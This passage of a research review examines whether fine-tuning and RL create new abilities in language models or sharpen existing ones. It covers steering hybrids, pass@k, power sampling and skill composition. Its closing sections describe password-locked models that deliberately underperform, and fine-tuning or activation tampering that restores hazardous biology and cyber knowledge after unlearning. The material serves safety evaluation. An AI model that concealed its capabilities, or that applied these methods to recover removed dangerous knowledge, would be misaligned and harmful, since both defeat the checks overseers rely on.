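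| Thinking model | Training | GSM8K | Recovered | MATH-500 | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 69.5 / 95.5 / 97.2 | 94% | 61.1 / 81.8 / 95.8 | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | SFT-distillation | 69.4 / 78.4 / 97.6 | 32% | 61.0 / 66.4 / 97.5 | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 69.7 / 77.9 / 97.9 | 29% | 60.9 / 66.3 / 98.3 | 14% |

The average of 76% includes some very high figures for small models and easy problems. On MATH-500 and the third benchmark, both harder than GSM8K, the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter RL models recovered between 49% and 60%. The hybrid therefore lacks about half of what RL added to the larger models on harder problems.

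The hybrids for RL-trained models applied a vector to only about 5% to 12% of tokens. To check that the vectors had a specific effect, Venhoff and colleagues changed one part at a time in two of these hybrids, which normally recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH-500. Picking the kind of step at random cut the recovery to between 20% and 28%. Replacing the vectors with random directions of the same length made the hybrids worse than the starting models. Steering at random places in the text also made the 1.5-billion-parameter hybrid worse than its starting model, while the 32-billion-parameter hybrid still recovered 28% of the gap.

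These results don't show that the starting model could do as well alone, because the hybrid uses the thinking model at every token. The thinking model's predictions determine where to intervene, and its activations determine which vector to use. If 30 tokens in a 500-token answer each receive one of 15 vectors, the choice of places and vectors could in principle carry about 280 bits, far more than a numerical answer requires. The vectors are unlikely to pass on particular answers, because the same few are used for every problem. But they can guide what the starting model does next, and choosing the next step well may be a large part of being good at mathematics.

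The vectors are also trained. Fifteen vectors for a 1.5-billion-parameter model contain about 23,000 numbers, not counting the network that sets their strength. This is far more than the 13 parameters in Morris and colleagues' smallest well-known update, so the vectors might have added something the starting model lacked.

The low figures for distilled models are harder to interpret. Venhoff and colleagues take them as a sign that distillation changes the steps themselves, but acknowledge that their way of training vectors may have missed what distillation changed. DeepSeek-R1 has a distinctive writing style, and some of the disagreements between the models may have been about wording. The hybrids for distilled models steered more tokens, between 12% and 24%, but gained less from it. Recovery was close to zero for the two smallest distilled models and higher for the two largest, perhaps because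 larger starting models can already carry out more of the steps.

QwQ-32B recovers about as little as the distilled model of the same size, even though it was also trained with RL. But its RL began after SFT, and the comparison starts from the pretrained model. Isolating the effect of RL would require starting from the SFT model instead.

### Features, dynamics and written reasoning

Two studies from 2026 found changes that a simple comparison of activations would miss. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained all the weights of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks. Activations before and after training stayed closely aligned, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 in all three layers tested. Chopra then described the same activations using sparse autoencoders with up to 262,144 dictionary entries, built for the original model.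 In a late layer, the similarity of these descriptions fell to 0.71 after training on GSM8K and to 0.56 after training on logical inference.

The two measurements are compatible. A cosine of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees, so the new activation has a component perpendicular to the old one that is 28% of its total length. Sparse features switch on only above a threshold, and a shift of that size can turn many of them on or off. High similarity between activations is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning left the computation unchanged. Some of the features that changed had no apparent connection with the task, and a changed feature may be a side effect, so counting these changes doesn't measure new ability.

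Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, looked at how activations change from one sentence of reasoning to the next. They compressed each sentence's activation to a short list of numbers z and fitted a model in which reasoning is always in one of a few hidden states:

zₜ₊₁ = Aₛzₜ + bₛ + noise

Each state s has its own A and b, which determine where the activation tends to go next, and the probabilities of moving between states are fixed. In all four pairs of models, switching between states was less random in the reasoning model than in its starting model. The two smaller Qwen models also used about twice as many states as before, while the count hardly changed for Llama-3.1-8B. The differences remained when Harrasse and colleagues included only problems that both models in a pair had solved.

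They suggest that RL may strengthen structure already in the starting model. But three of their reasoning models came from distillation and the fourth was QwQ-32B, so the comparison contains no model trained by RL alone. They also found that shifting a starting model's activations towards the reasoning model's pattern helped it with hard problems it had been failing. The guidance came from the fine-tuned model, as it did in Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid. The starting and reasoning models also wrote their own solutions, so some of the difference in their activations may come from differences in the text.

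In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give a reason to take that possibility seriously. They trained nearly linear readouts to predict the right answer from a model's activations, both before the model wrote anything and as it reasoned. In the Qwen2.5-7B family, post-training usually improved the readout taken before writing by less than five points. On the MATH benchmark, that readout improved by at most 12 points, while the accuracy of written answers rose by as much as 54.

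The readout from the pretrained model was already right every time on the easier levels of a set of true-or-false deduction puzzles. The same readout from a network with random weights was right about half the time, so the answers must have come from the pretrained weights. Post-training still raised the accuracy of the model's written answers by up to 13 points. By Jain and colleagues' definition, the pretrained model had this capability but did not fully use it. On most other tasks, the pretrained model's readout was only moderately better than guessing; on true-or-false MATH questions, for example, it was right 65% of the time.

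The readouts improved as a model reasoned, and more so in post-trained models. Zhang and colleagues ran counterfactual tests to find out why. The content of the written reasoning mattered most. More computation without useful content did not help, and differences between the models' weights had very little effect. This suggests that a pretrained model reading good reasoning reaches much the same internal state as a post-trained one, but lacks the ability to produce that reasoning reliably. That ability is close to what Venhoff and colleagues mean by knowing when to use each step.

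### How far reweighting goes

"Reweighting existing circuits" describes some kinds of fine-tuning much better than others. *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) compared twelve tasks directly, using LoRA adapters on three instruction-tuned models. When a model processes text, its attention layers store numbers for each token in the KV cache, which the model uses as it writes. In one version of the experiment, the adapted model processed the prompt, and the unadapted model then wrote the answer using the adapted model's cache. In another, the adapted model also supplied the cache for each token of the answer.

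Habits such as always answering in German, and broader tendencies, mostly carried over when the unadapted model used the adapted model's cache. After training on bad medical advice, an adapted Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The unadapted model gave none by itself, but gave them 4.8% of the time with the adapted model's full cache. The unadapted weights could therefore already produce these behaviours, and the adapter worked largely by changing how the model read the text. Skills such as turning sentences into a formal notation or Georgian spelling into pronunciation mostly did not carry over. This doesn't show that the skills were new, because an adapter could also bring out an existing skill while the model writes. With full fine-tuning or a higher learning rate, the habits depended less on the cache.

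Reweighting therefore seems to describe changes in style and disposition well, since fine-tuning only has to make the model more likely to do something it can already do. It only partly describes entity tracking, where the old circuit survived but more than half of the improvement depended on additional heads. It may not describe Pythia's arithmetic, since the model usually answered incorrectly before fine-tuning and many connections changed, although some of the components may have existed already.

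The evidence for reweighting is stronger for RL than for distillation, but it comes mainly from a single family of RL-trained models on mathematics, and about half the gain on harder problems remains unexplained. As with the tiny updates, the two kinds of training also use answers from different sources, so either factor could explain the difference. None of these experiments tried SFT on a model's own correct answers. Sampling many answers from the starting model is a more direct check on RL, because the starting model gets no help from the fine-tuned one.

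## Tests of whether fine-tuning goes beyond the starting model

If fine-tuning only makes existing answers more frequent, the starting model should also produce those answers if sampled enough times. Researchers check this by sampling many answers to each problem from both models and counting the problems each model solves at least once. They have mostly tested RL on mathematics and programming, where software can grade thousands of answers.

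### How pass@k works

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If each answer is independently right with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that answers a problem correctly 2% of the time has about an 87% chance of getting it right at least once in 100 tries, because the chance of failing all 100 is 0.98^100, or about 13%.

A fine-tuned model can score higher than its starting model with one try per problem but lower with 100 tries, where a problem counts as solved if any try succeeds. Suppose a starting model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on each try, and RL raises that chance to 90% for six of them but lowers it to zero for the other four. With one try per problem, the starting model scores 5% on average and the RL model 54%. With 100 tries, the starting model scores 99% and the RL model 60%. The two models score about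 the same at 18 tries.

### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they mainly compared the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with versions that Zeng and colleagues had trained by RL. They used six benchmarks, ranging from GSM8K to AIME24, the 30 problems of a hard American school competition in 2024. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem and gave both versions of a model the same prompt, without worked examples.

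The RL models were ahead at one try, but the pretrained models overtook them within tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter pretrained model was ahead by about 9 points at 128 tries. Two other RL models with strong AIME24 scores started far ahead of their pretrained versions but also ended up behind. Yue and colleagues saw similar reversals in programming and in maths problems with pictures, where the starting models had already been instruction-tuned.

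They also listed which problems each model solved. On AIME24, the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 problems, and its RL version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one part of a programming benchmark, the starting model solved 19 of the 20 problems that the RL model solved.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the RL models' ways of reasoning were already present in the starting models. Part of their evidence is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. The RL model's solutions had low perplexity under the pretrained model, suggesting that it might have written them itself. But this test covered only two problems, and a few decisive tokens can be very improbable without changing the average much. Suppose five tokens in a 1,000-token solution have probability 1/1,000 instead of 1/2. Perplexity rises by only 3%, but the whole solution becomes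 about 30 trillion times less likely.

In a more controlled experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems. The table shows its scores during training with GRPO, the form of RL used in the TinyLoRA experiments.

| RL steps | Training problems, 1 try | 256 tries | New problems, 1 try | 256 tries | MATH-500, 1 try | 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
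| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

At step 150, the RL model was still slightly ahead of the starting model on MATH-500 at 256 tries. The models that Yue and colleagues trained with five other RL algorithms were also slightly ahead, and three of the six RL models were slightly ahead on the new competition problems too. The differences are small, but they don't fit the claim that the starting model always does better when given many tries.

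After step 150, accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new problems, and the share of new problems solved within 256 tries (pass@256) fell by more than 4 points. The model seems to have specialised in the 2,000 problems it saw repeatedly. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that such overtraining lowers pass@256 whether or not the model also learns something from RL, so a lower score doesn't show that it learned nothing. In the paper's experiments, some problems that the starting model had failed in 256 tries became solvable during RL, while others stopped being solvable.

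Some of this movement would happen without any training. A model with a 1-in-256 chance on a problem has a 63% chance of solving it in 256 tries, so two such evaluations of the same model would give different results on that problem 46% of the time. A comparison of training runs in the same work is more convincing, because training only on problems with no right answer among eight samples raised pass@256 above the starting model's on two benchmarks, while training on easier problems could lower it.

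With longer training on more varied problems, a model trained with RL might eventually overtake the starting model. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes the claim that RL can find new solutions if the tasks are novel and training lasts long enough. Yue and colleagues trained for 450 steps on one set of competition problems, so their results don't test that claim.

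SFT-distillation did clearly expand what Qwen2.5-Math-7B could solve. After training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, its pass@k stayed well above the starting model's at every k tested. This agrees with Venhoff and colleagues' finding that steering recovered much less of the gap for distilled models than for RL-trained ones.

### Lucky guesses and familiar problems

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the AIME24 problems that the pretrained model occasionally got right without showing any working, which left 18. They then read the solutions that reached the right answer on the hardest of these. The pretrained model had answered seven correctly. They could judge its solutions to six, and five of those had at least one valid solution. The RL model had answered six correctly, four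 of them with a valid solution.

Even with the full working, it can be hard to say whether a correct answer counts as luck. One of the pretrained model's solutions, printed as correct in the paper, concerns 900 residents who own various items. The model sets up the right equation, but adds four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and then adds two others to get 805 instead of 905. The method is sound, but the model reaches the right answer, 73, only because the two errors happen to cancel.

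Guessing can't explain the whole pattern, because the curves also cross in programming, where a guess will almost never pass every test. Contamination is harder to rule out, because a model that saw the test problems in pretraining may recall an answer after enough tries. RL also had little room to improve on MATH-500. The pretrained Qwen2.5-7B solved 96.2% of the problems in 256 tries, so RL could have added at most 19.

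### Is one success in 10,000 a capability?

A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 tries needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of success. At 1,000 tokens per answer, that is 30 million tokens, which might be affordable for one valuable problem if an automatic checker can identify the right answer. Without a checker, the right answer would be hard to find among thousands of wrong ones, and the most common answer would probably be wrong.

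Repeated sampling also has to start over with each new problem. After successful RL, the model may solve similar problems on the first try, so training saves work overall if there are enough of them. Some tasks also allow only one attempt, because a failed attempt has consequences. A 1-in-10,000 success is therefore better described as a capability that takes many attempts to recover than as one the model has or lacks. Anyone with ordinary access to the model, a way to check answers and enough patience can recover it without changing the weights.

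### Changing only how answers are sampled

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, looked for a way to get good answers from a starting model without training or a checker. They sample whole answers in proportion to

p(answer)^α

where p is the probability the model gives the answer and α is 4 in their main experiments. An answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. This is a direct form of sharpening, which means making a model's likelier answers likelier still.

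A common way to make a model's output less random is to lower the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. This can give quite different results from sharpening the distribution over whole solutions. For example, if opening A leads to one solution with an overall probability of 40%, and opening B leads to two solutions with overall probabilities of 30% each, then B is the more probable opening. Sharpening token by token with α = 4, which raises each probability to the fourth power and renormalizes, therefore picks A only 16% of the time. Sharpening whole solutions with the same α picks A 61% of the time, because A leads to the most probable solution.

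No one can list every possible answer and calculate its probability, so Karan and Du use an approximate method called Metropolis–Hastings. The model writes a block of up to 192 tokens. The algorithm then picks a random point in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything after it. It tends to keep whichever version the model gives higher probability, after correcting for how likely each was to be proposed. It does this ten times before moving on to the next block. On MATH-500, the method generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

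| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling recovered about 87% of RL's gain on MATH-500. Lowering the temperature alone recovered 67% for one and 54% for the other, so much of RL's apparent gain came from comparing it with very random sampling. Power sampling beat RL on a programming benchmark for all three models, but RL was a weak baseline there because it had used only maths problems and, for Phi, had lowered the programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

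Later work made the method more efficient. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, found that whole-answer sharpening mostly changes a few points where the model is uncertain, so they concentrated the rewriting at those points. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports a version that is 7 to 40 times faster and did at least as well as the original in 13 of 16 comparisons.

Power sampling did much worse in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). On MATH-500, it raised the pretrained Qwen3-4B's score from 71.1% to 73.5%, while RL reached 84.4%. The paper's ordinary sampling already used a fairly low temperature, so sharpening the distribution further could add less. On harder AIME problems, power sampling gave no consistent gain. It also nearly doubled the share of answers that ended in repetition, from 6.7% to 13.1%. This may be because power sampling favours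 probable text, and repeated text is easy to predict.

Zhang and colleagues then took the token from the RL model wherever the two models' top choices differed, and used the pretrained model for the rest. On 120 AIME problems, this raised the pretrained model's accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the RL model alone. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the RL model, but that is around 250 tokens in an average answer, and the pretrained model relied on the RL model throughout, as in Venhoff and colleagues' hybrids.

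The RL model nearly always opened with the word "Alright", and making the pretrained model do the same raised its accuracy to 13.2%, which accounted for 35% of the gain. Anyone with the starting weights can add that word, though they might not think to try it without the RL model. At later points where the two models disagreed, using the pretrained model's top choice helped only a little. The RL model was making different choices there, which power sampling had not found.

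### Composing known skills

Most of these tests used mathematics that the starting model may have seen before. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead used an invented task, so the researchers could control what the model had learned. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One function removes repeated letters, so "tiheass" becomes "tiheas". Another function could then reverse that string to give "saehit".

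Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned each function separately through rejection fine-tuning, which samples answers from a model, keeps the correct ones and runs SFT on them. The prompts used to generate these answers included the function definitions, but the training prompts left them out, so the model had to learn what each function name meant. In the second stage, it practised problems that combined two functions, with only a right-or-wrong reward. The test problems used functions that had not appeared in this second stage.

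After RL on two-function problems, the model solved 64% of new two-function problems. Its accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on three-function problems and from 1% to 15% on four-function problems. RL on single functions alone left accuracy near zero on problems with three or more. On five-function problems, a model trained on both single and paired functions led the starting model by 4 points with one try and by about 25 with 1,024. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite on standard benchmarks, where the lead shrank with more tries.

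Yuan and colleagues also ran repeated rounds of rejection fine-tuning on the same two-function problems. The resulting model solved only 15% of new two-function problems and never exceeded 2.6% on three-function problems. Both RL and rejection fine-tuning trained the model on its own answers, so RL's advantage here can't have come from the source of the answers. This comparison is close to the one missing from the work on tiny updates and circuits. RL also learns from wrong answers, which rejection fine-tuning discards, and this may be part of the reason it did better.

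RL also changed the kinds of errors the model made. Before RL, more than half of its failures on three-function problems came from ignoring some of the functions. After RL on two-function problems, it no longer made this mistake, and most of its errors came from applying a single function wrongly. The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training on string composition raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from 17% to 35%, but only in a model that had already learned the basic Countdown skills.

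It is less clear that composition was new to Llama. Its pretraining presumably included a lot of code with one function inside another. The first stage then trained it on about 116,000 examples with a single function each, which may have taught it to stop after one. RL may have partly restored its earlier behavior. Testing the original Llama on two-function problems, with the definitions in the prompt, would help settle this.

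Improving at individual steps can also look like gaining a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of steps falls exponentially with the chain's length. If a model gets each step right 60% of the time, it completes a 20-step problem about once in 27,000 tries. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model completes the problem 12% of the time. Pass@256 would rise from about 1% to nearly 100%, even though the model had learned no new kind of step.

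Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, followed this process in a small artificial world. They pretrained a model on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, then trained it with RL that rewarded only correct final answers. The model first became more reliable at single rewrites. It then began to merge several rewrites into one valid step, and it solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more samples. These shortcuts appeared only when the pretraining data had taught the model the individual rewrites and organised them into procedures that RL could compress.

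### What RL needs to start from

Other researchers have tried and failed to reproduce learned composition. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model had to solve three to five small algebra problems in a row, passing each result to the next. RL helped a great deal if the earlier SFT had included some two-problem chains, but otherwise it didn't help at all, even though the model could solve each problem on its own. The paper describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found something similar with chains of four string functions.

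| Study | Composition taught before RL | Problems used in RL | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | none | two functions | 64% on two functions, about 30% on three |
| *Select and Improve* | none | three to five parts | no improvement |
| *Select and Improve* | two-part chains | three to five parts | large improvement |
| *Compositional Self-Improvement* | none | four functions | below 3% |
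| *Compositional Self-Improvement* | warm-up on composed problems | four functions | from about 40% to 50% |

The results may disagree because the failures came from RL on longer chains, while Yuan and colleagues started with two functions, which their model could already solve given enough tries. They sampled 16 answers per problem and skipped problems where all 16 were right or all were wrong. A model that succeeds 1% of the time gets at least one right answer to learn from on about 15% of problems, but a model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries gets one on only about one problem in 600. A direct test would be to run RL on two-part algebra chains in the setting of *Select and Improve*, again without any examples of composition beforehand.

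Studies closer to ordinary mathematics also suggest that RL has to include composed problems. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models by RL on pairs of separate maths skills, and most did well on each skill but failed when a problem needed both. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model reached 69% accuracy on three-part problems when two-part problems were added to RL, compared with 40% after RL on ordinary problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%.

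Ma and Anand, in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, give SFT a larger role. In their program-writing task, SFT on a handful of composed examples taught the model to compose if it could not solve them by a shortcut, while ten times as many examples with shortcuts had no effect. RL preserved this ability but did not extend it to deeper compositions. This conflicts with the gains on longer chains in the other studies, so RL may not always help a model compose more deeply, even once it has started to compose.

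Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that whether RL creates new capabilities depends on what the starting model can do. Qu proposes measuring, before training, how often the model produces a complete, correct solution and how reliably it carries out each step when the problem is laid out for it. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some could do every step but gained nothing from RL because they never sampled a complete solution. A modest amount of training on composed examples was enough to make RL work.

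This explains much of the conflict between the early papers. Yue and colleagues mostly tested problems that the starting model could solve within a few hundred tries, and RL made those solutions more frequent. Yuan and colleagues trained on problems the starting model could solve and tested on longer ones that it mostly couldn't. Their result is good evidence that RL can produce a model that solves problems the starting model couldn't solve in any practical number of tries. But the task was artificial, and nobody has yet shown how much of RL's gain in ordinary mathematics or programming comes from solving such problems.

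### New facts

It is much easier to show that fine-tuning taught a model facts than that it taught reasoning, because researchers can invent facts that no pretraining text contains. Tan and colleagues, for example, used random eight-digit identification numbers. After SFT, the adapter was on average 2.6 bits short of storing a full number, which gives about a one-in-six chance of producing it on the first try. No plausible number of samples from the starting model would match that.

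SFT puts the number in the training data. RL with a right-or-wrong reward could hardly have taught it, because the model would have had to guess the number before earning any reward. A model guessing at random among 90 million possibilities would have a 0.1% chance of hitting it in a run of 90,000 answers, about as many as in the main TinyLoRA experiment.

At 2 bits per parameter, a rank-8 adapter on a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix could hold about 5,000 such numbers. A rank-1 adapter across an entire 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million parameters and could hold about 230,000. These are rough upper limits, because the 2-bit figure comes from smaller models and an adapter would also have to store which number belongs to which person.

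Most real facts need fewer bits, because a model can partly predict them. If it can already narrow a new minister's party to two equally likely options, learning the party takes one bit. Storing a fact is easier than using it. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment, after the pretrained model was fine-tuned on recent news events, it still missed most two-step questions about them.

It can be hard to tell whether fine-tuning taught a model a real fact or made the model better at recalling it. For example, an obscure person's year of birth might appear once in the pretraining data. Pass@k doesn't help much because there are so few plausible answers. A model choosing at random among 100 years would hit the right one in 256 tries 92% of the time. Testing with random numbers or events from after pretraining avoids the problem.

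### Sharpening, composition and storage

These experiments separate three kinds of gain, which broadly match the situations Qu describes.

| Kind of gain | What the starting model can do | Typical sign after training | Clearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpening existing answers | produces right answers at a practical number of samples | large gain at one try, little at hundreds | RL on MATH-500 |
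| Composing existing skills | does each step, but rarely the whole problem | gains that persist or grow with more samples, including on longer problems | RL on string functions |
| Storing new information | can only guess | right answers that sampling from the starting model would not find | random identification numbers |

The boundary between sharpening and composition depends on how many samples the researcher draws. Distinguishing composition from storage requires the right list of steps. Qu warns that a model may fail a test of a single step because the test presents the step badly. The model may also solve the whole problem by a route the researcher hadn't thought of.

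One training run can produce all three kinds of gain. Training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions may have made good habits more frequent in the distilled Qwen model, taught it how to combine steps, and taught it theorems it didn't know. The distilled model's higher pass@k curve shows that it can solve more problems, but not how much each kind of gain contributed.

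## Capabilities that were hidden or removed, and how fast they return

Another approach is to start with a capability that a model definitely has, hide it or try to remove it, and measure how much fine-tuning brings it back.

### Capabilities behind a password

Greenblatt and colleagues hid capabilities in password-locked models. They trained a model to imitate good answers when the prompt contained a password, and a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. In coding, for example, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to write programs as poor as those of Pythia-1B, which has about a billion, unless it saw the password. The locked model's score with the password shows how much capability there is to recover.

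Greenblatt and colleagues then fine-tuned the locked models on demonstrations without the password and tested them on new problems. In tasks with long answers, such as coding and maths, one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. They suggest the difference arises because a long answer contains more information and is harder to memorise. A letter choosing one of four options carries at most two bits on average, so 300 letters carry at most 600 bits, and a single long program could carry a similar amount.

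A model can't learn to program from one example program, but the example can indicate which of two familiar kinds of answer to give. Other results support this explanation. Demonstrations from one easily recognised group of problems unlocked performance on the rest, and fine-tuning on one task could unlock other capabilities, whether they were locked by the same password or a different one. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, the locked models became more accurate than Llama 7B itself, so the additional accuracy must have come from their own weights.

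Even so, these models stayed below their score with the password, however many of Llama's answers they trained on. The style of the demonstrations mattered as well as their quality. On one task, explaining what was wrong with a faulty program, training on reference explanations left a large gap, while training on explanations in the style the locked model had learned closed nearly all of it.

With only reasonably good demonstrations to start from, reinforcement learning could still recover most of the hidden performance if the researchers could score the answers. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when nobody can write good demonstrations, for instance because the model's hidden ability exceeds that of human experts.

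Password-locked models are probably easier to unlock than models with natural latent capabilities. The locking data included good answers to 40% of each set of problems, so the model had already been trained on the behaviour the researchers later wanted. A pretrained model may instead have learned the parts of a skill from scattered texts without ever combining them.

### When prompts and steering fail

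Hofstätter and colleagues made hidden capabilities harder to recover by using circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal activations on chosen inputs, as well as ordinary password-locking. They then compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning as ways to recover those capabilities.

On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden capability of both kinds of locked model, but steering did not. In code generation, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. Training it to stop refusing requests was enough, even without examples of good code. Combining techniques also tended to help.

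Coding may be harder to unlock because the model has to keep working properly for hundreds of tokens, whereas a multiple-choice answer is only one letter. A prompt that partly restores the model's activations might let it pick the right option but not finish a program.

These results also suggest that more access doesn't always make recovery easier, since prompting did better than steering, which requires access to the model's activations. Steering had closed much of the gap in Venhoff and colleagues' hybrids, but there a fine-tuned model chose when to apply each vector.

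### What a relearning test measures

Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge or capabilities from a model. It usually uses a forget set of text covering what the model should lose and a retain set covering what it should keep. One widely used method, RMU, pushes the model's activations on the forget set towards a random direction while keeping its activations on the retain set close to what they were before.

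After unlearning, a low test score could mean that the knowledge is gone or that the model can no longer use it. A relearning test is meant to distinguish between the two by training the model briefly on related material and measuring how much the score recovers.

Retraining can show whether an unlearned model still holds the knowledge, but only if the test questions cover facts that the retraining left out. Suppose a model has unlearned the dates of 100 historical events. If we retrain it on 80 of the dates and it then recalls the other 20, it must have kept those 20 in its weights, because the dates of 80 events don't determine the dates of 20 unrelated ones. Retraining it on all 100 would show very little, because a model that never knew the dates could learn them from the same training.

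Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, use a test that Deeb and Roger (2024) introduced in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They split the forget set into 80% and 20% parts that share as little information as possible, unlearn both, retrain the model on the larger part and score it on the smaller one. They cite recovery rates above 88% from Deeb and Roger's work. In their own experiment with events of the twentieth century, unlearning with RMU cut the score from 68.4% to 33.0%, and retraining on other events raised it to 64.3%.

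Comparing the model with one that never had the knowledge would make the test even stronger. Retraining might raise the score for other reasons, such as practice with the test's format, but the comparison model would benefit from these too. Jain and colleagues used this control with their story-writing models, which relearned plot twists faster than a model that had never seen any could learn them. For a large model, the control requires a second pretraining run, so researchers often rely on held-out questions alone.

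### Sixteen steps and five documents

Most of the recent tests use WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses gets about 25% right.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then tried eleven ways of recovering the biology knowledge these methods were meant to remove. Five changed only the prompt. The other six were tampering attacks, which change the model's weights or activations. The table gives the best prompt-only result and the best tampering result for some of the unlearning methods, along with a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of the model's general writing and answers.

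| Unlearning method | Biology score after unlearning | After the best prompt | After the best tampering | Writing and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning was especially effective and could undo even the best unlearning methods within 16 steps. For representation rerouting, the technique behind circuit-breaking, the best prompts recovered about 5% of the lost score and tampering recovered about 91%, which resembles the result for locked coding models. A developer who tested only with prompts would conclude that the knowledge was gone, although anyone with the weights could restore most of it.

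Fine-tuning also tended to recover more capability than the best prompts did across the unlearned models. Che and colleagues therefore suggest using fine-tuning to estimate cautiously what undiscovered prompts might achieve, even for a model whose weights are private.

The fine-tuning data were biology papers from either the forget set or the retain set. The forget set includes the papers the test questions were based on, so some of the recovery could be new learning. This makes the design weaker than Deeb and Roger's split, though 16 steps is little time to learn a whole field.

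In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) needed even less fine-tuning to recover removed knowledge. They first removed biology and cybersecurity knowledge together from Zephyr-7B, using a method related to RMU. One version pushed the model's activations in a random direction, and others used directions associated with truthfulness, sentiment or refusal. The researchers then trained each model on five cybersecurity documents from the forget set, with three passes over each. They also tried a test without retraining, in which they compared the unlearned model's activations with the original's and cancelled the typical difference.

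| Direction used for unlearning | Cyber score after unlearning | After training on five documents | After cancelling the change in activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.3% | 42.3% | 41.1% |
| Truthfulness | 26.2% | 28.1% | 40.6% |
| Sentiment | 25.7% | 25.9% | 41.5% |
| Refusal | 27.2% | 27.5% | 41.0% |

The original model scored 43.3%, so five documents recovered 94% of what the random version had lost. The test has 1,987 questions, and five documents could contain the answers to only a few of them. The same five documents also raised the random version's biology score from 26.8% to 58.1%, compared with 63.9% for the original model. This is stronger evidence that the knowledge was still there. Documents about cybersecurity can't have taught the model biology, so the training must have undone a change that was suppressing both subjects.

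The other three versions barely responded to the five documents, so by that test alone they would have seemed to have lost the knowledge. Cancelling the change in activations brought nearly all of it back. An average difference between two models' activations is very unlikely to contain the answers to nearly 2,000 questions, so the weights must still have held them. The activation test is of little use to an outsider, because it requires the original model, and anyone who has that model can simply use it.

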